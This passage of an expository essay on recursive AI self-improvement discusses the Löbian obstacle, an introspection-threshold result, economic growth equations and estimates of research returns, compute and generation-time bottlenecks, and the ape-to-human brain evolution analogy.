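The obstacle is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb showed that a logic of this kind can prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true") only if it can prove P. Take P to be "0 = 1". Then □P → P means that the logic never proves a contradiction, and Gödel had shown that no consistent logic of this strength can prove that about itself. The agent therefore cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in 2013.

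Adding the missing principle as an axiom makes the logic inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares give an example of how badly an agent could then behave. The agent's goal is for someone or something to press a button eventually, and it can press the button now or wait. If it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the goal seems certain to be met, so the agent waits. The same argument works at every later step, so the button never gets pressed.

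One partial solution is for an agent to start with a strong logic and give its successor a slightly weaker one, because a stronger logic can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. Seven added levels of strength allow seven rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares also describe an endless sequence of logics, each of which can prove that the next is trustworthy for a limited class of statements, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

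Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties from one version to the next. But Fallenstein and Soares report that the button paradox arises in almost the same form in one probabilistic system. The problem also extends beyond agents that write formal proofs about code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds it in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and proposes two others that avoid it.

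Greater intelligence alone doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, because a more intelligent agent that uses the same logic is subject to the same theorem. The obstacle doesn't prevent an agent from improving itself if it accepts good evidence instead of proof, as human engineers do when they test a new system. It matters most to anyone who wants certainty that a long line of successors will keep to the original purpose.

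### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to prove something about a threshold for AI. They proposed introspection, by which they mean only a program's ability to simulate itself, as the counterpart of von Neumann's critical size. Their construction has three stages. A simulator runs a given program for at most T steps, an evaluator scores the result, and a modifier uses the score to produce a changed program. The limit of T steps ensures that the process always finishes, as Kleene's theorem requires. The theorem then implies that there is a program that puts its own code through all three stages and outputs a successor that can do the same.

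They proved four properties of such programs:

- Completeness: a finite series of self-rewrites can lead from any such program to any other program whatsoever. No part of the code is immune, including any safety rule written into it.
- Necessity: under two assumptions, a system that can make any chosen edit to any part of itself must contain a description of itself and the machinery to read it.
- Undecidability: no procedure can determine, for every possible rewrite, whether it meets a given standard of performance.
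- Equivalence: if the evaluator checks proofs and the modifier searches for them, the program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine, and Schmidhuber's optimality theorem applies to it.

Completeness is weaker than it may sound, because the proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and reaches the target by going through all possible strings of symbols in order of length. For a program 1,000 bits long, that could take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 302 digits. According to the paper, the result still matters for safety, because it means that a rule that must never change has to be enforced from outside the program.

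The claim that a self-rewriting system must be able to describe itself depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that nothing outside the system supplies its code, and the second is that the system computes its own edits, which excludes random mutation. Under the first assumption, the system must be able to produce its own full text. A finite text cannot contain a complete literal copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system must generate the copy from a description, as a quine does.

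But most software can read its own code from a disk. Zhang and colleagues reply that a system that does this still depends on outside support and is not fully autonomous. That is true, but needing a disk does not make each improvement smaller or slower. They also class random mutation with the degenerative processes below von Neumann's threshold, which is questionable because in his scheme, machines above the threshold evolve through random changes to the tape.

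Zhang and colleagues conjecture that below some level of self-modelling, an AI's attempts to improve itself will stall or make it worse, and that above this level, improvement can continue. They acknowledge that their theorems don't establish this, and they leave open whether any such threshold would be sharp or gradual. The conjecture extends the theorems, which apply to programs with an exact description of themselves, by analogy to AI systems that know themselves only partially.

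They also judge that present language models fall below the threshold and have only "quasi-introspection", or scattered and unreliable self-knowledge. They give three reasons:

- There is no established evidence that a deployed model can read and control its own weights, which are far too large to fit in the text it can take in at once.
- A single pass through the network does a limited amount of computation, though a model can partly get round this by writing out intermediate steps.
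- What a model says about itself may only repeat patterns in its training text.

This is an assessment of how the models are built, and Zhang and colleagues say that it doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They add that current self-improvement loops tend to stall after a few rounds, as their conjecture predicts, but they also blame unreliable feedback and the harm done by training models on their own output. We therefore can't conclude from the stalling that a lack of introspection causes it.

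### Where intelligence would come in

The quine has perfect access to its own code and no intelligence, so if runaway self-improvement depends on a particular ability, that ability is more likely to be predicting what a change to the code will do. The same distinction applies to language models. Computers store a model's weights as exact bits, so a program can copy them without error, contrary to Zhang and colleagues' argument that a model's self-description can only be approximate because weights are numerical. However, the copy would not show which weights to change.

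*Embedded Agency* (2019) says that to an agent that is part of the world, even its own future self is "just another part of the environment". Such an agent could therefore work on a successor from outside, as human engineers work on language models. Self-knowledge matters more if the successor should share its maker's goals. *Embedded Agency* points out that a human or an AI may not fully understand its own goals, which makes them hard to pass on. An AI with poor self-knowledge might therefore be able to build a more capable successor, but not one it could trust.

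The undecidability result, which applies a 1951 theorem by Henry Rice, does not prevent improvement in particular cases. It rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every possible program, but a self-improving system only has to judge the few changes it is considering. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that this is worth the short time it takes, without calculating the exact benefit. Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not cover such a change, because performance in the theorem depends only on a program's answers, not its speed.

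*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a working interpreter (a program that runs other programs) whose rules can be changed by the program it is running. Each change must come with a proof, accepted by the proof checker Lean, that programs which already worked will still give the same results. One permitted change makes the expression (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, multiply the numbers to give 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. A change that would double every numerical result is refused because no valid proof exists.

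Amin suggests that language models could propose both the changes and the proofs, and people would need to trust only the small program that checks the proofs. That would replace the Gödel machine's blind search with informed guesses, and a wrong guess would waste only the time spent checking it. The proofs in this example show that a change does no damage to existing programs, which is much easier to define than improvement. To prove that a rewrite would make an AI better at AI research, someone would first have to define research ability precisely enough for a proof checker to use.

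## Growth equations and the numbers put into them

A better AI adds to the research effort, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Economists use an equation to compare these two effects, and most of the recent work on the intelligence explosion starts from it.

### The standard equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as a model of how research drives economic growth. For AI software it reads:

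dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work.
- β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and A quadruples, the same team achieves only half the percentage growth it did before.
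- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is positive, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises. Jones attributed steady technological growth to a growing population, which kept supplying more researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. A company with a fixed stock of chips, C, can run more AI researchers as its software becomes more efficient, so L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives:

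dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β) = kA^p

Here k is the constant δC^λ, and p = 1+λ−β is the growth exponent. If p is 1, A grows by the same percentage every year. If p is below 1, that percentage falls as A rises, and if p is above 1, it increases.

The exponent p is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Researchers often use the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns parameter, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth fades when p and r are below 1 and accelerates when they are above 1, but their values otherwise differ. Ord uses the letter "r" for the exponent, while most economists who write about AI use it for the ratio. Here p is always the exponent and r the ratio.

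Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, p is 1.25 and r is 1.5, so each doubling takes about 0.84 times as long as the last. The tenth takes 11 weeks, and by the end of it, 5.2 years after the start, A has grown a thousandfold. The doubling times add up to 1/(1 − 0.84), or about 6.3 years, so A reaches infinity at that point. With λ = 0.35 and the same β, p is 0.85 and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 11% longer than the last, and the thousandfold gain takes nearly 17 years.

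No real system would reach infinity, but Ord points out that an accelerating curve might still describe AI progress well for a while.

### A large jump without a runaway

The equation helps distinguish a sudden increase in the pace of research from a pace that keeps increasing. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, the proposed trigger is an AI that can do every task in AI research. Its arrival would first multiply the research workforce, and the value of r would then determine whether progress sped up further.

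Automating AI research could enormously enlarge the workforce doing it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about half a million tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models.

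Even if λ were only 0.35, a thousandfold increase in research labour would make progress 1,000^0.35, or about 11, times as fast. In the fading example above, efficiency would double seven or eight times in the first year instead of once. Growth would then slow, but it would take about 23 doublings, spread over eight years, to fall back to its old pace. An r below 1 therefore rules out a runaway but not an intelligence explosion, which only requires years of progress to happen in months. This calculation assumes that research needs only labour, which is the assumption critics attack most often.

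Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could weaken the loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. The standard equation includes only diminishing returns.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort has grown. If efficiency doubles every six months while the number of researchers doubles every year, r is 2.

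Eth and Davidson gathered measurements of efficiency from several fields. The compute needed to run image-recognition systems at a given level of performance halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. For language models, the compute needed for training halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The cost of running them took less than four months to halve, but that figure also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of six months for both training and running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their range for r as 1 to 4. The lowest central estimate it lists is 0.83, from computer chess.

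Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in a field as a stand-in for research effort and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The value was 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). For reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71.

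Chan and colleagues worked out what such values would mean after full automation. They averaged the values for the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about nine doublings, or 17 months.

The result depends on more than r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, but the usual assumption is that λ can't exceed 1, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would then need 17 doublings and take about 32 months. Efficiency would have to rise more than 100,000-fold, which may not be possible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency can rise by between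 6 and 16 factors of ten before software reaches its limits. That range is assumed rather than measured, but it would leave room for even this slower path.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models took from computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. Chan and colleagues add that compute grew rapidly over the same period, so some apparent gains from better software may have come from more chips. If so, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

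Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. In continuous annual rates, compute grew by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, total research input grew by about 1.15, while efficiency grew by about 1.1. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives an r of 0.96. Their estimates of r therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, depending on how they measure research effort.

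### Whether experiments need ever more compute

Researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips available for those tests doesn't increase. It is unclear how far more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones, or they might just wait longer for the same chips.

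Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the threshold depends on this. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which says how easily research labour can replace research compute. At 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions. The higher σ is, the more easily one replaces the other. In the terms used here, their conditions for explosive growth are:

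| How labour and compute combine | Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Labour replaces compute easily (σ above 1) | λ > β | r above 1 |
| Middle case (σ exactly 1) | labour's share × λ > β | r above 3, if labour's share is one-third |
| Labour replaces compute poorly (σ below 1) | β < 0 | Ideas must get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion with no growth in their numbers.

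Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, a measure of how easily computing and researchers can substitute for each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. That gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests easy substitution. But the largest models also grew. If a useful experiment has to be close in size to the best current model, each experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

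The choice between these two estimates matters more than any refinement of r, and the data can't settle it. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Lacking better data, they assumed that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

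Ho and Whitfill applied the middle case to their own figures. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, labour accounts for one-third, so every estimate of r must be divided by three. This lowers the value for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and the one for computer vision to 0.42. Growth then fades under all of the central estimates.

A compute bottleneck might still leave room for a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) considers a formula in which labour is a fairly poor substitute for compute, with a σ of about 0.83. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a decade of progress would take four months. This isn't runaway growth, because the pace could rise no further. If σ were zero, adding researchers would not raise the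 pace above today's.

It would help to know whether small experiments show what works in large models. Henry Josephson reports some discouraging evidence in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a guest post for the research organisation Epoch AI. He summarises his team's research as finding that the algorithmic improvements that helped most at large scale were those that took the most compute to find and check. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research might improve this. Ho and Whitfill propose to test the question directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they discover.

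Data could also be a bottleneck. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. The same is true of much AI research, since an AI can change a training method and see whether the model learns faster. In biology, a computer can check less of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving AI but much less so at other valuable work.

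### Tasks that resist automation

Tadepalli objects to treating all researchers as interchangeable. If L is just a quantity of labour, some large number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks instead. In his model, capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

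Tasks that only people can do limit research, however much AI labour there is. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the limit is 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) times what people could do alone, where σ measures how far extra output on one task can make up for too little on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0, research can become at most ten times as productive, which is the limit Thorstad described. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 for σ, the limit is about 370 times.

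In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires capability to improve fast enough to keep raising the ceiling, and efficiency to improve fast enough to supply the labour needed to approach it. Efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks humans still do, while capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of AI labour ever more thinly over a growing number of tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own returns parameter, and both must be above 1 because the lower one sets the long-run pace.

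For efficiency, Tadepalli divided the growth rate of AI efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of research staff, 0.86, and got returns of 1.07. For capability, he combined the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete with data on how long such tasks take people, counted only the growth due to software, and got returns of 3.45. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

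Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. In 49% of them, efficiency and capability both met their conditions, and an explosion followed. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

The rate of efficiency progress matters most. No simulation with a rate in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Published measurements of this rate differ more than tenfold. The cost of running models that reach a given score on hard science questions implies a rate of 1.17 a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and attributed nearly all of a 7,000-fold gain since 2012 to changes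 that help only as models get larger. The remaining gain was 2.6-fold over 11 years, or a rate of 0.09 a year. If that rate applies when compute stops growing, efficiency returns are far below 1.

The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it does not address Whitfill and Wu's argument. It also assumes that some tasks always remain for people, and that an AI with better judgement than any human researcher is worth no more than a cheaper AI of ordinary ability. Dropping either assumption could make an explosion more likely.

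### How long one round takes

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a better AI could speed up research as soon as someone thought of it. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve reaches infinity.

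If every round takes at least a month, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too. To reach infinity by a certain date, the rounds must shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit before it. Rounds that halve in length each time, as in Chalmers's example, shorten quickly enough, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, do not, because their sum grows without limit. The size of each gain matters much less. If the rounds keep halving, even adding 1 to A in every round is enough to reach infinity.

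Growth can be faster than any exponential without having an asymptote. Suppose every round takes a year and squares A, so that it goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. This sequence eventually overtakes every exponential curve, yet A is finite at every date. The standard equation cannot produce such growth, because any p above 1 leads to an asymptote. Ord concludes that the asymptote comes largely from the form of the equation, and that very fast growth without an asymptote is the normal case when the model includes generation time. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would therefore not show that AI was heading for an asymptote.

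A minimum generation time of three months would also cap the growth rate in the worked example. If each doubling takes one generation, growth stops speeding up at the ninth doubling. Efficiency then grows 16-fold every year, compared with twofold at the start.

Chan and colleagues say training is the most important slow process, since a large run can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by using more efficient methods that reach the same level of ability with less training. Ord expects such savings to run out. Some improvement loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting its own scaffold, but they change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research and soon stop yielding gains. At the other extreme, a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades to develop.

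He thinks growth could plausibly go through several phases. It would start at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI takes over the research and generation times fall. Once generation times can fall no further, growth would settle at a steady exponential rate, much faster than at the start. It would then level off as AI nears some limit. Only the period of falling generation times would count as a runaway.

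### What kind of threshold the equations contain

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, which plays the same role as k in Fermi's pile. The number is the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and divided by the added difficulty of the next improvement. If an improvement could make research 12% more productive but a third of that gain is lost along the way, 8% remains. If the next improvement is 10% harder, the reproduction number is 8/10, or 0.8.

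In the standard equation, the gain is λ and the added difficulty is β, so the reproduction number is r if nothing is lost along the way. Cunningham and colleagues instead add up the strengths of two feedback loops. One runs from existing software to the difficulty of improving it, with strength 1−β, and the other runs through AI's work as a researcher, with strength λ. These strengths add up to p. All four measures (p, r, Burtsev's number and the sum of the loops) put the threshold at the same point.

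None of these models puts the threshold for runaway growth at a particular level of intelligence. In the standard equation, growth accelerates from any starting value of A if p is above 1. Burtsev says explicitly that the threshold need not be crossed at any particular level of capability. He illustrates this with simulations in which AI research ability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods. As AI improves, more of its contributions survive the development process, but further progress also gets harder. In one simulation, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, rises above 1 about a tenth of the way to the limit and drops back below 1 at about three-tenths. With stronger feedback it starts at 3.75, and with weaker feedback it never reaches 1. The values are illustrative, but the simulations show that the same AI could be on either side of the threshold, depending on the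 research process around it.

In the weakest simulation, the reproduction number stays below 1 throughout, yet AI reaches four-fifths of the limit 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. Several companies can also have a combined number above 1 when each is below 1 alone. If each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's, their combined number is 1.1. The delay in the loop still limits how fast improvements can build up. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month delay, an initial gain takes at least about ten months to double, however much research the companies do.

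Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated which side of the threshold AI is on. They measured capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They calculate that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a reproduction number of about 0.6. They add that the figure has been rising, so the threshold could be close, and that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

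Many of these models assume an intelligence threshold. The step from L to CA assumes that AI can already do everything a human researcher does. Below that level, more copies may not help. Ho and Whitfill remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. Chan and colleagues likewise note that many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Tadepalli's model has no such threshold, because AI takes over research gradually, but it can still produce an explosion.

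None of the equations includes self-reflection. If it matters, it has to act through quantities already in them, for example by letting AI do more of the research tasks or by making the next improvement easier to find. A sudden gain in self-reflection could then push the reproduction number past 1, but so could cheaper experiments or a faster way of testing new models.

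## Apes and humans: what a larger brain did and did not bring

In the growth equations, research speeds up smoothly as AI improves. Human evolution seems to include a more abrupt change. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor from about six or seven million years ago, and their brains have similar structures, yet only humans have industry and science. People who expect a sudden leap in AI often cite this as a precedent. Whether it is a good one depends on how much of the difference comes from the brain, and on whether such a change is likely to come as late in AI development as it did in evolution.

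### How much the brain changed

The brain cavity of a fossil skull is close to the size of the brain it held. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists average brain cavity volumes for hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. The average for living chimpanzees is 405 ml.

| Species | When it lived | Average brain volume |
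|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | about 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml (one skull) |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5 to 4.3 million years ago | 300–350 ml (one skull) |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 ml |
| *Kenyanthropus* (or *Homo*) *rudolfensis* | about 1.9 million years ago | 788 ml |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | from under 2 million years ago | 959 ml |
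| *Homo naledi* | about 300,000 years ago | 512 ml |
| *Homo floresiensis* | about 100,000 years ago | 426 ml (one skull) |
| Neanderthals | until about 40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene (before about 12,000 years ago) | | 1,499 ml |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | | 1,330 ml |

Living people therefore have about 3.3 times the brain volume of a chimpanzee. The ratio is similar for neurons, which *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* puts at 86 billion for humans, 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. The gap is smaller in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives humans about 16 billion neurons there, although the averages in three separate studies ranged from 10 to 21 billion. *The elephant brain in numbers* estimates 8 billion cortical neurons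 for chimpanzees, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 5.6 billion for the African elephant, whose brain is much larger than ours.

Humans have roughly twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the cortex has the same layers and the same mix of cell types in all these species. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain has the proportions expected of any primate with that many neurons. The human brain seems to be an enlarged ape brain with no new parts.

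Brain size alone doesn't explain the difference between apes and humans, however. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn an *Australopithecus* into a human, it would probably have happened much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference lies in how the brain works. Fossils also show that new abilities appeared without larger brains. According to Tattersall and colleagues, australopiths were making stone tools, which today's apes don't do, before about 2.8 million years ago. Yet *Australopithecus garhi*, which probably butchered animals with such tools 2.5 million years ago, had a brain of 450 ml, practically the same size as that of its much earlier relative *afarensis*. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that *Homo floresiensis*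 had sophisticated tools, although its brain was barely larger than a chimpanzee's.

### What growing brains imply about returns

Yudkowsky's argument from these fossils is more careful than the bare comparison with chimpanzees. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscles or the immune system. Natural selection should divide energy so that a little more would bring the same benefit in any part of the body. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, or if extra neurons added little thinking, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better brain design must have raised the value of additional brain tissue, and that the returns to added thinking weren't falling steeply.

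He concedes that this gives almost no numbers. But it does count against the claim that every equal step in intelligence needs many times more hardware than the last, because brain size increased only three- or fourfold from *Australopithecus* to modern humans.

Brains can also evolve to be larger because they become easier to feed. Tattersall and colleagues think that stone tools did much to improve the hominin diet, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that still holds back other apes. Suppose that the benefit of a brain rises only with the logarithm of its size, as in Yudkowsky's "fizzle", while the burden of feeding it rises in proportion to size. The best size is then inversely proportional to the burden per gram, so if that burden falls to a third, the best size triples. Brains could therefore have tripled despite steeply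 falling returns. Nobody knows how much the burden fell, but Yudkowsky's inference holds only if it fell too little to explain the growth.

It also matters whether the growth was sustained. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined measurements of 233 fossils from 14 earlier studies and found four phases:

- Little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago.
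- Growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago.
- Little change from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago.
- Growth from 0.7 million to about 10,000 years ago.

The boundaries are blurred, and the pattern depends on how finely one divides time. Growth looks steady when a single line is fitted to all 3.2 million years, but finer divisions make it look closer to no growth. Gingerich grouped the fossils into blocks of 100,000 years to match the precision of their dates.

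In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues analysed 285 skulls. Unlike Gingerich, who treated the fossils as one broad lineage, they separated the species and allowed for body size. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. Such acceleration would be expected from a feedback loop in which larger brains and something else, perhaps language or technology, each made the other more valuable. But it could also have happened because competition among hominins came to depend more on brains. Yudkowsky himself thinks selection on intelligence almost certainly became stronger, and says this could explain the acceleration even if each unit of selection brought only a constant gain.

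These studies differ on the pace of brain growth, but neither fits a constant pressure towards larger brains. For about 800,000 years, the benefits of a larger brain apparently didn't outweigh its disadvantages. Average brain size has also fallen by about 11% since the Pleistocene, which is why Tattersall and colleagues regard modern human thinking as a departure from the trend towards larger brains, not its culmination.

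Yudkowsky's second argument comes from population genetics. A mutation that gives its bearers 3% more offspring has about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population. In a population of 500,000, spreading takes about 875 generations, or 22,000 years. If the advantage is a hundred times smaller, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to over two million years. He concludes that evolution can't build a brain from improvements that hardly matter, so even the last mutations to spread must have had appreciable benefits.

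Those benefits were in surviving offspring, though, while an AI needs benefits in research, and the two can differ. Von Neumann, whom Yudkowsky uses as his example of extreme intelligence, had one child. Being slightly cleverer than a rival might also bring a large reward in a contest for mates, and Yudkowsky accepts that any such effect would make the evidence less relevant to AI. The fossil record makes it hard to believe that returns to intelligence collapsed below the human level, but it can't show that they were rising, and it provides no estimate of the returns parameter r.

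### Was evolution selecting for technology?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to improve fast but without a sudden leap, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his explanation of why humans seem to be an exception. He argues that chimpanzees did not evolve under selection for technology, science or sharing knowledge. A group gains a great deal when its members teach each other, but the teacher gains little, and natural selection acts mainly on individuals and cannot plan ahead. Evolution could therefore have gone millions of years without a simple change that might have made chimpanzees far better at technology. Once circumstances favored such skills, they improved quickly.

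On this account, the leap was in something evolution had not been optimising. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in a long written exchange. Yudkowsky accepted that evolution had not selected for the ability to develop technology, but thought this missed the point. He argued that natural selection adds genes slowly and that few separate chimpanzees from humans, yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people can also design nuclear power plants. He concluded that some fairly small change to an ape's brain must open up many fields at once, whatever process finds it. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but less than a tenth of the effect on the world.

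He added that an AI could go further than an ape that acquired the same ability. Engineers can run a working design on a hundred times as many chips, whereas a hominin's brain had to fit through the birth canal.

Both positions allow that a simple change could have made chimpanzees much more capable. They differ over whether AI developers would overlook such a change for years and find it only once they had large amounts of compute to apply to it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides Christiano's argument into two claims. It gives a rough probability of 50% that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. If the claims are independent, the chance that both hold is 15%. The essay says these figures are very hard to pin down, but still finds Christiano's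 argument plausible.

It sets the second figure low because researchers have overlooked important ideas before. Many dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Researchers also let training determine the details of a neural network. If they train it on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader skills emerge, they may miss something important, as evolution did.

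How much this matters depends on the ability. Developers already want AI systems that can do AI research, and they test for it, so the ability to design successors is unlikely to go unnoticed as technological ability did among apes. Christiano's reply is persuasive for that ability, but weaker for one that nobody measures or one that helps only when several others are already in place.

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to a related version of the analogy, in which evolution corresponds to the training of an AI and the human mind to something inside the AI that learns much faster than training can teach it. This comparison overlooks that genes did not carry what an individual had learned, so each child started again, whereas developers can train the next model on what the last one produced.

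### What individual apes and children can do

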